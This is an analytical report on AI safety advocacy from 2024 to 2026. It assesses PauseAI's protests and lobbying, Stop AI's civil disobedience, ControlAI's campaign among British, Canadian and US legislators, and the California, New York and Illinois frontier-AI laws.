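PauseAI works mainly on public mandate, political will and crisis response. Its claim to influence the major powers is its least convincing, given where its branches are. It replies that treaties often begin with a few countries and others join later, and cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But neither ban required the leading powers to give up anything they valued as much as they value frontier AI.

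The plan also includes a quicker way to bring about a pause, by cutting off the chip supply. PauseAI points out that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, that TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and that TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. If any one of these firms stopped, PauseAI argues, the whole industry would have to pause. In the two-company game, both companies would lose their supplies at once, so neither would have to trust the other.

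This overstates what one firm could do. Google designs its own chips, so pressure on Nvidia alone would not be enough. Even if TSMC or ASML stopped, AI companies could go on training with the chips they already had, but could not keep adding more. The suppliers also have no commercial reason to stop voluntarily. PauseAI would therefore have to persuade the governments with power over them, chiefly those of the US, Taiwan and the Netherlands. That takes the same kind of political pressure as a treaty, but on fewer governments.

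### Approaching members of parliament in Australia

Some PauseAI volunteers in Australia say they came to lobbying as beginners. One founder of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, began contacting politicians in early 2025. Another, who works in IT, spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician.

The IT worker's first meeting, with a politician's staffer, went badly. The staffer said that frontier AI was not the MP's department, that the MP could do nothing about it, and that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer went home demoralised. Surveys showed that about four in five people were concerned about AI's negative effects, so the volunteer found it hard to believe that no constituent had raised it. The volunteer later decided that most people who worry about AI don't write to anyone.

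The Australian group has since made the process much easier. It gives new volunteers sample emails and compares the replies each version gets. Organisers tell people that making contact matters more than the wording. An experienced volunteer will join a newcomer's first meeting, discuss it with them afterwards, or go in their place. In Tasmania, an MP offered a meeting after a single letter from one volunteer, who asked the maths teacher to attend.

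It seems that an ordinary person can get a meeting with fairly little effort. It is harder to tell whether the meetings achieve anything. The maths teacher, commenting on PauseAI's appeal, thinks they are changing some politicians' views, though "way too gradually", and doesn't mention any resulting vote or bill.

The volunteers argue that Australia has good relations with the US and trades heavily with China, so its government could help bring the two countries together. A prospective donor guessed that a treaty was about three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the figure. The comparison matters to someone deciding where to donate, though hardly to someone who lives in Australia.

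### The marches

On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026). They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to support a pause publicly. About half came with Pull the Plug, the march's other main organiser. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for a later event, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres among its concerns, but not superintelligence. Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", Transformer reported.

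PauseAI later claimed that at an assembly after the march, people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". One attendee disputed this, saying that groups of about eight had each listed their worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee also noted that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction.

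The San Francisco protest in March was smaller. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, organised it under the name Stop the AI Race, and Transformer put the crowd outside Anthropic's office at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Elmore and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave speeches. The protesters wanted each company's chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did too. In Transformer's view, such a conditional demand could attract only limited support, which is probably right. The demand is still sensible, because a company that makes this promise does not risk being the only one to slow down.

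The movement grew suddenly in September 2026. Stories about AI agents hacking companies were in the news, and an Anthropic researcher had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, recalled that its first protest in 2023 had consisted of him and one other person.

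PauseAI's next big London march, on 21 November, went from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the turnout at around 1,000. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported only "hundreds", and is probably more reliable because it comes from a news agency. Two weeks later, several hundred people demonstrated with PauseAI's Swedish branch in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026). A rally in Berlin at the start of November drew about 90 people.

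American turnout has been less even. Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people came to the rally outside the technology conference, in the same week as the September surge in Britain. More than 100 protested outside Anthropic when its shares began trading in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

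The most ambitious American action was a national walkout on 20 October to "freeze AI". It included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, which KQED covered in *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Stop the AI Race among its partners, but not PauseAI US.

PauseAI UK estimates that its protests double in size about every seven months. At that rate, a turnout of 300 in February would grow to a little over 700 by the November march, which is consistent with both reports. The organisation hopes to bring a million people to Westminster. From a base of 1,000, this would take ten doublings, or nearly six years, and many of its members expect superintelligence before then. PauseAI UK responds that an AI disaster could bring people in much faster.

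The surge in September was a small test of that idea, with mixed results. Even if "tens of thousands" of new supporters means only 20,000, at most one in twenty marched in November. This fits McAdam's finding that conviction alone does not get people to turn up. It also supports PauseAI's argument that it needs organisers in place before a crisis, although it had planned for its money to run out next month.

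### What PauseAI has obtained

PauseAI's best claim to have changed a company's behaviour involves Google DeepMind. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. TIME's article about the letter established that Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI offers only the timing as evidence that the letter contributed to this change. If it did, the letter achieved more than any march has, but the change affected testing and did not slow AI development.

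The other results are mostly access to politicians. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a conference that PauseAI held there in February 2026. At the conference, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, suggested that the code of practice under the Act could move towards restricting development beyond certain levels of capability. PauseAI UK helped arrange a debate on AI safety in the British Parliament and drafted some of the speeches. The German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 153 professors support its appeal for an agreement on AI safety. For the AI summit in India, twelve national groups ran a joint campaign that sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries.

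These results are respectable for about $200,000 a year, but all of them are forms of public attention. Judging by PauseAI's own account of its record, no legislature has passed a rule because of it. No company has publicly promised it a pause.

### Stop AI and the argument over breaking the law

PauseAI does not allow its members to do anything illegal. Stop AI, which activists in the San Francisco Bay Area founded in 2024, favours non-violent civil disobedience and wants a permanent ban on AI that could match or surpass human beings. Police have arrested several of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

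Supporters of protests that risk arrest point out that suffragettes and civil rights campaigners used their arrests to win attention. Trazzi, who once went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office, thought no company would notice a small, brief, legal PauseAI protest he had attended. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he argued that campaigners put pressure on a company by coming back every day and "actually being annoying".

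The two groups disagree partly because they hope to attract different people. A campaign that can rely on only a few dozen supporters may need arrests to get noticed. PauseAI hopes for thousands, and many of its British members had never campaigned for anything before. Such people are likely to avoid a group whose members go to jail. A disruptive group might also make them think worse of a peaceful one, but Transformer found that the radical flank effect, the influence of a movement's more extreme wing on support for its moderate wing, can be positive or negative.

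In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat that a senior member of Stop AI had purportedly made. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence. The incident was particularly damaging to Stop AI, because its blockades depend on people believing that the protesters will do nothing worse.

### The case against a mass movement

Some people who want AI to be safer oppose building a popular movement. In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that one would probably do more harm than good. PauseAI's 2026 appeal addresses most of the same objections, though it is not a direct reply to him.

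Leicht thinks that a movement needs a simple, stable demand, but the right AI policies keep changing. If campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the compute in a training run, their demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Supporters tend to see any change of goal as a betrayal, so the movement would have been stuck with that demand. PauseAI agrees that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". It demands only a pause and lets others set the thresholds.

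PauseAI has the stronger argument here, because a demand to stop until it is safe to continue doesn't go out of date when models improve. Leicht's own example supports PauseAI. He describes the campaign to take Britain out of the EU as very successful because it focused on one policy, and objects that AI safety has no equally ambitious goal. A treaty to halt frontier AI is surely as ambitious. The drawback of such a simple demand is that a politician can satisfy a vague wish for a slowdown with a measure that does little about the danger.

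Leicht's argument about measuring success is stronger. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, and move on from seat belts to speed limits when the figures justified it. There is no such figure for the risk of extinction. Leicht adds that some apparent victories could even be harmful, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but continues to use them internally. PauseAI counts emails, volunteers and marchers, which measure the movement rather than the danger. It has no real answer to this objection, and neither do the lobbyists and researchers Leicht prefers.

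He also worried that a movement funded by AI safety donors would make all public concern look fake. Politicians pay attention to a few thousand angry people because they may represent millions, but only if nobody seems to have put them up to it. In 2025, popular opposition helped persuade 99 senators to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thought it worked because it was plainly genuine. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, has since made the accusation Leicht predicted, aiming it at protests in the US and Poland.

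The charge that the protest is manufactured fits PauseAI poorly. Its budget for three years would barely pay for a small office of lobbyists, and its largest surge in support followed a warning from inside an AI company. Opponents would probably make the same charge against any protest, whoever paid for it. But PauseAI is now asking the same donors for up to $3.5 million a year, and the charge would be easier to believe if they gave it the money.

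Leicht also feared guilt by association, which has happened to some extent. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Anyone can join the server, so the connection is weak, but it was enough for news reports to name PauseAI. One person's words had already caused trouble for the Center for AI Safety, which parted with its new director of public engagement after little more than two weeks over clips in which he spoke of burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the language.

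PauseAI treats association with violence as the one failure that could be catastrophic if it did not act fast, and promises to disown anyone who advocates violence. Transformer makes a better argument on PauseAI's behalf, that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to attacking someone. The climate movement told people for decades that the stakes were existential, and there was no comparable rise in attacks on oil executives. This is somewhat reassuring, though it is hard to know how many violent people a movement calms and how many it provokes.

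Leicht would rather see several narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular interest in AI. He cites Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to take over, and their mistakes do less damage to safety researchers, but they have little reason to ask for a pause.

### Who would control the movement?

Leicht expected the movement's wider grievances to displace concern about extinction, because anger at technology companies is easier to organise around than an argument about losing control of AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, feared the same thing. He told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups, citing the dispute over data centres' water use.

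A more cynical version of the argument has circulated among people in AI safety. It is that PauseAI is gathering a great deal of political will without the skill to control it, and that more capable political operators will take control of that political will. Those operators might be the AI companies. The companies could set up a self-regulatory body, get it a place on the panel that decides which AI research is too dangerous, and then forbid everyone else's research in the name of safety while continuing their own. The precedent usually cited is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US created in the 1880s to restrain the railways and which the railways arguably came to use against their competitors.

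PauseAI accepts that this could happen but thinks it can prevent it. It contrasts itself with Occupy Wall Street, which gathered people who shared a grievance but had no clear demand. PauseAI's view is that a movement with a specific demand, trained local leaders and a habit of suspicion towards the industry should be harder to steer. One of its volunteers gave the small example of a proposal from Australia for ethical investment guidelines that would consider companies' contribution to catastrophic risk. When it came up at a meeting of national groups, a representative who had worked on climate change pointed out within minutes how companies could exploit it, and described how they had done so through greenwashing.

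These precautions protect PauseAI better than they protect its cause. The central organisation can expel a branch that abandons the message, but it can't stop a senator from citing the November march to support a bill that the companies wrote. Such capture happens while officials are drafting the details of a law, which PauseAI has chosen to leave to others. It therefore relies on policy groups to notice any loophole and on its own members to care enough to object.

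The movement also shows signs of drifting away from its focus on extinction. The maths teacher in Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. PauseAI's second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", deliberately uses worries about work to introduce people to the larger danger. This may be good recruitment, but not everyone who joins because of work will come to care about extinction. The volunteers in Australia respond by bringing every conversation with a politician back to extinction, but PauseAI's speaker at the London march apparently did not return to the subject.

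Still, the argument from capture applies to any attempt at regulation, including the private lobbying that its supporters prefer, although a small group of negotiators may find it easier to keep control of their agenda. To show that PauseAI should not exist, the argument's supporters would have to show that a captured law is worse than no law. It could be worse if it entrenched the companies most willing to take risks, but a law that left only a few companies in the race might also make the race easier to stop.

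Public anger about AI is growing with or without PauseAI. On 5 December 2026, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for disruptive protest, brought hundreds of people to Downing Street without needing PauseAI, according to Mills. They demanded state controls on AI and data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. If he is right, safety campaigners who stay at home will leave others to direct the anger, which is the best argument for PauseAI.

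### Why many researchers keep their distance

Many AI safety researchers want a slowdown, yet few endorse PauseAI. Elmore once suggested that her group's protests were small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Others have more substantial doubts. Some would settle for the ability to pause, which is roughly what "Pacing the Frontier" requested in July 2026, and think politicians would accept it more readily. Some believe one adviser with access to the White House can do more than thousands of marchers.

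In 2022 Scott Alexander worried that open opposition to the AI companies would alienate safety researchers' friends there, and PauseAI US has forced people to choose between that opposition and those friendships. Elmore publicly tells people who work for AI companies that they are doing wrong, and several safety advocates have objected to what they regard as personal attacks on them or their colleagues. A PauseAI US employee defended the principle, arguing that anyone who sees a serious chance that a company will destroy humanity should not work for it, even in sales. That position is consistent, but it makes endorsing PauseAI US awkward for anyone who works at Anthropic, has a spouse who does, or receives a grant from the company.

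Fournes, who also worked in finance, explains the reluctance by comparing researchers and politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does keeps their clients, but one who loses money alone is out of business. Similarly, an expert who calls for a pause alone risks looking foolish, but could do so safely as part of a large enough movement. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why so many experts signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence while keeping away from PauseAI. They were evidently willing to ask for a ban publicly, so they seem to be avoiding the protest movement itself, or perhaps the people in it.

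Protest groups and policy groups need each other. PauseAI borrows a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought successful movements need citizens who understand the problem, organisers, reformers inside institutions, and rebels. It sees itself as the organiser and groups such as ControlAI and MIRI as the reformers. The reformers can benefit from this arrangement. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's conference that she agreed with its position but needed more public support, which a policy paper could not have supplied.

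The movement depends heavily on insiders. Its volunteers rely on researchers' work when they meet politicians, and one in Australia said the meetings could not succeed without it. The surge of September 2026 began when an Anthropic employee gave a warning much like the one PauseAI had been giving for three years. That month, while PauseAI's supporters stood outside Downing Street, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings". Foot reported that she meant warnings from the people "at the forefront" of developing the technology.

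## ControlAI's campaign among legislators

ControlAI, a nonprofit founded and run by Andrea Miotti, wants an international prohibition on superintelligence and tries to win one by briefing legislators individually. Its staff began contacting British parliamentarians at the end of 2024 without knowing any of them. By May 2026, 125 of them had signed ControlAI's statement about superintelligence, and in September one of its supporters introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. PauseAI also meets politicians but relies mainly on volunteers, while ControlAI uses paid staff.

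### From a briefing to a public position

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to write policies against superintelligence and the abilities that could lead to it, such as automated AI research and hacking. Developers of advanced AI would need a licence and, before running a model, have to show that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The second step is to explain the risk to everyone with a part in the democratic process, from legislators to civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position on those policies.

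A ControlAI staff member writes to a legislator without having been introduced, explains the risk of extinction at a meeting, and ends by asking for public support for a short statement. Supporters may later speak about the risk in Parliament or propose a law. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, compares this process to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people get from each stage to the next. They think even a new graduate can take charge of one of these numbers and "make it go up".

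Each supporter is also supposed to make the next one easier to win, because joining a list is less risky for a legislator when colleagues are already on it. The British figures only partly support this. The share of briefed legislators who gave ControlAI their support rose from a little over a third in the first three months to about half by May 2026. But the list grew more slowly after the first year. ControlAI took a year to reach 100 supporters, or about eight a month, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It then added 25 in five months, or five a month. The most receptive legislators may have signed first, or the staff may have had less time for recruiting once they were also working on legislation.

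### Why ControlAI talks about extinction

Miotti and colleagues argue for openness on the grounds that a ban would require countries to accept slower progress in general-purpose AI and give up economic and military advantages. Officials facing those sacrifices will look for half-measures, and ControlAI thinks only people who understand that human survival is at stake will reject them. Its staff therefore campaign on extinction alone and do not try to make people dislike AI for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute took almost the opposite approach, bringing together people with very different worries.

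ControlAI also thinks that the main obstacle is ignorance. Its staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and say that most had never had extinction risk explained to them and had not heard of the one-sentence statement that AI company leaders signed in 2023. Lawmakers were not much impressed that the leaders had signed a statement once, because they would expect someone who feared the end of humanity to keep talking about it.

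Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who is now ControlAI's US director, and his co-writer Gabe had already made the argument more harshly. They accused people in AI safety of lying when they privately wanted progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly backed milder policies to protect their influence. They complained that this made anyone who openly asked for a stop look like part of a fringe. One commenter replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that is more likely to pass. Another, who worked in animal advocacy, thought no social movement would have got far without compromise. A third suspected that many of the supposed liars did not believe AI progress should stop.

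The wage example is a good answer to the charge of lying, and it describes ControlAI's practice in Britain fairly well. ControlAI says openly that it wants a ban, but it has asked British legislators to sign something milder. Its sign-up rate suggests that talk of extinction doesn't frighten politicians away, but the rate covers only those who agreed to a meeting, and there is no comparable figure for a quieter approach.

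### What the British parliamentarians signed

The British statement has three short paragraphs. Signatories first note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They then welcome specialised AI for science and medicine but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, they ask the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they do not ask for a ban or a pause.

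The most detailed count is in lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, whose two writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Of the 125 signatories in May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster: about 46 in the Commons, or 7 per cent of its 650 MPs, and the rest in the Lords. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Signatories included Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. About three members of staff did the outreach, holding more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office.

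About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so dozens of people probably signed by email or before their meeting began. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which won only an estimated five to ten supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature.

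Two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk followed in the House of Lords. When peers asked about superintelligent AI in January 2026, the government replied that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether it was achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The MP Iqbal Mohamed secured a Commons debate in December 2025, but it took place in a chamber where MPs cannot vote (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). PauseAI UK, like ControlAI, encouraged such debates and helped to arrange one.

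The campaign's first attempt at a binding rule came in March 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The Commons had not considered it by May.

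### The United States, Canada and Germany

By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). In the US, about one staff member had briefed 18 members of Congress and met staff from more than 90 congressional offices by the spring. ControlAI now puts its US total at more than 100 members of Congress and staff. Most of them are evidently staff, who can inform politicians but cannot vote on legislation.

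ControlAI's best evidence that its method works elsewhere comes from Canada. Its only employee there had no policy experience but briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and had briefed 100 by May. The Canadian Parliament then held several hearings on the risks of AI. Miotti and Leahy testified, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

Canadian signatories also agree to much more than British ones. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records that they want their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI copied this text so closely for Germany, where it also has one employee, that an English version of its *Campaign Statement* for Germans still named Canada as the negotiator.

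With $50 million a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and would match its British effort in every other G7 country. In an appeal for funding, Miotti and colleagues guess that they would have about a 10 per cent chance of achieving a worldwide ban on that budget, and about 30 per cent with $500 million. ControlAI chose the G7 because its members are the most powerful countries that ControlAI is confident it can influence democratically. China is not among them, so the ban would still depend on China agreeing with the G7 or giving in to its pressure.

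### Where the British AI bill stands

Britain's Labour Party promised action on frontier models in its election manifesto, but the government has repeatedly delayed even a consultation on a bill. One witness told the UK Parliament in October 2025 that ministers had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". By December the government was giving assurances that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

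The other bill is ControlAI's. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would create criminal offences, with large fines or prison as possible penalties, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security by subverting or displacing the human authorities. A court could apply this definition more easily than a comparison with human thinking, but somebody would have to judge a system's abilities before anyone built it. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* therefore includes powers to monitor and control AI development.

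On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. They also wanted him to build "a coalition of the willing" and use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach, but it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's next stage, a second reading, for 13 November, but private members' bills very rarely become law without government support.

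Three days after the letter, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a much broader law, with a single AI regulator and protections covering the whole supply chain (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee made 20 recommendations, including duties on developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, and the government had two months to respond (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). A government spokesperson first responded by praising Britain's AI Security Institute, without promising a bill (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026).

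Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at his party's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the infrastructure to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that lawyers disagreed. A developer can train on licensed material, and one who uses unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit from the owners. Breese also reported that Burnham promised at the same conference to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and then to develop a "new global code" for the technology.

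### How much credit belongs to ControlAI

ControlAI clearly deserves credit for the text of Sobel's bill, and some for the support behind it. Its influence on the Joint Committee on Human Rights is much less certain. Sobel chairs the committee, and another of its 12 members, Sir Desmond Swayne, has signed ControlAI's statement. But the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is largely about discrimination, privacy and how people can seek redress, none of which ControlAI campaigns on. Others also wanted a broad bill. Lord Holmes led a Lords debate on one in June, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), and argued that citizens, creative workers and businesses all needed it.

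The government's interest in national security measures is closer to what ControlAI asked for. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the parliamentary campaign, also welcomed Burnham's decision to have the AI minister attend cabinet. But ministers had other reasons to act in 2026, when AI agents were attacking companies and government websites and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction. On the four-level scale, ControlAI's British campaign has reached the level of public attention. The manifesto promise was a public commitment, but Labour made it before the campaign began.

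### Do the signatures matter?

Legislators can sign ControlAI's statement with little political risk or effort. Labour MPs who sign are asking their own party's government to keep its promise, and the dozens of legislators who apparently signed without a briefing may not have thought hard about superintelligence. ControlAI keeps asking supporters to do more. It counts public declarations about extinction or preventing superintelligence by lawmakers it has briefed, and had recorded 21 in Britain when it had about 120 supporters there. The September letter is better evidence of commitment, because more than 70 parliamentarians supported an actual ban.

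The post by lgonza compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others and finds that it recruited legislators unusually fast for its size, though fast recruitment does not show that the campaign has influence. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law, which is even easier than signing up to ControlAI's campaign, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act about three and a half years after the climate campaign began. Friends of the Earth also had around 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, while ControlAI has far fewer voters behind its signatures.

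Backbenchers, the MPs who hold no government post, do not control the government's agenda. Ministers do, and the AI industry meets them far more often than ControlAI does. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI replies that governments respond to prevailing opinion, including opinion in Parliament, and it plans more work with ministers and officials. It has also presented its draft bill to the prime minister's office, according to its *Campaign Statement*. Backbenchers have had influence before. In 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for a referendum on leaving the EU, which Britain eventually held. But they rebelled on a subject that many voters already cared about, and no such rebellion has happened over AI.

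Miotti and colleagues think they can win with less money than most political campaigns because almost nobody wants to die. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* called this a disagreement between mistake theory, the view that bad policy comes from ignorance, and conflict theory, the view that it comes from opposing interests. ControlAI is right that many politicians have never heard the argument. But as in the two-company game, people who know about a danger may still race if they expect their rivals to. A minister could accept everything in a briefing and still decide that it's too risky for Britain to act first.

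Britain also hosts few frontier developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work abroad. ControlAI sees a British ban as a first step that would make other countries more likely to act, so the bill includes a duty to seek a global one. If Narayan is right that Britain cannot build superintelligence anyway, the country would give up almost nothing by banning it. The ban would then be easier to pass, but it would give the US and China little reason to follow.

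Some of the politicians most worried about AI also want Britain to build more of it. *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (Oxford Martin School, 2026) reports that academics told MPs in July 2026 that Britain could lose access to the most advanced foreign systems. Berger wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, but her idea of success also includes "serious and significant investment" in British AI. These aims are consistent, because a country can build medical AI without building superintelligence. But if the investment produced a British frontier developer, a ban would have more to restrain and be harder to pass.

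## The alliance behind American state AI laws

A few American campaign groups got an AI safety bill through a state legislature months before ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians. The governor vetoed it, but weaker versions have since become law in California, New York and Illinois. The campaigners have joined child-safety groups, trade unions and politicians of both parties to stop the federal government from overriding such laws, and in 2026 their side spent tens of millions of dollars on elections.

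### The defeat of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train, a threshold that almost no model then in use reached. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year.

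If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. A company that had spent $1 billion on training compute would have risked a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation.

Three groups helped write the bill and campaigned for it, which in California makes them its sponsors. They were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode, and Economic Security California, which works on economic inequality. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including limits on the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed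 its costs.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress. Some critics feared it would harm open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because developers might be held responsible for what other people did with them. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead of the states, and much of the industry has argued the same since. Most big AI companies fought the bill, although Scott Alexander had imagined in 2022 that they might welcome rules that shut out smaller competitors.

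Both houses of the legislature passed SB 1047 by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a small specialised model used in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous. That criticism of the threshold is fair, but it seems unlikely to have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same compute threshold and far weaker duties.

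### What the later laws kept

That law was SB 53, also by Wiener. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The table compares all four bills, using the RAISE Act as amended in 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
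| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the full duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
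| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with most duties from 2028 |

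SB 53 kept the safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models. A company must now publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, though the state cannot reject the plan for being too weak.

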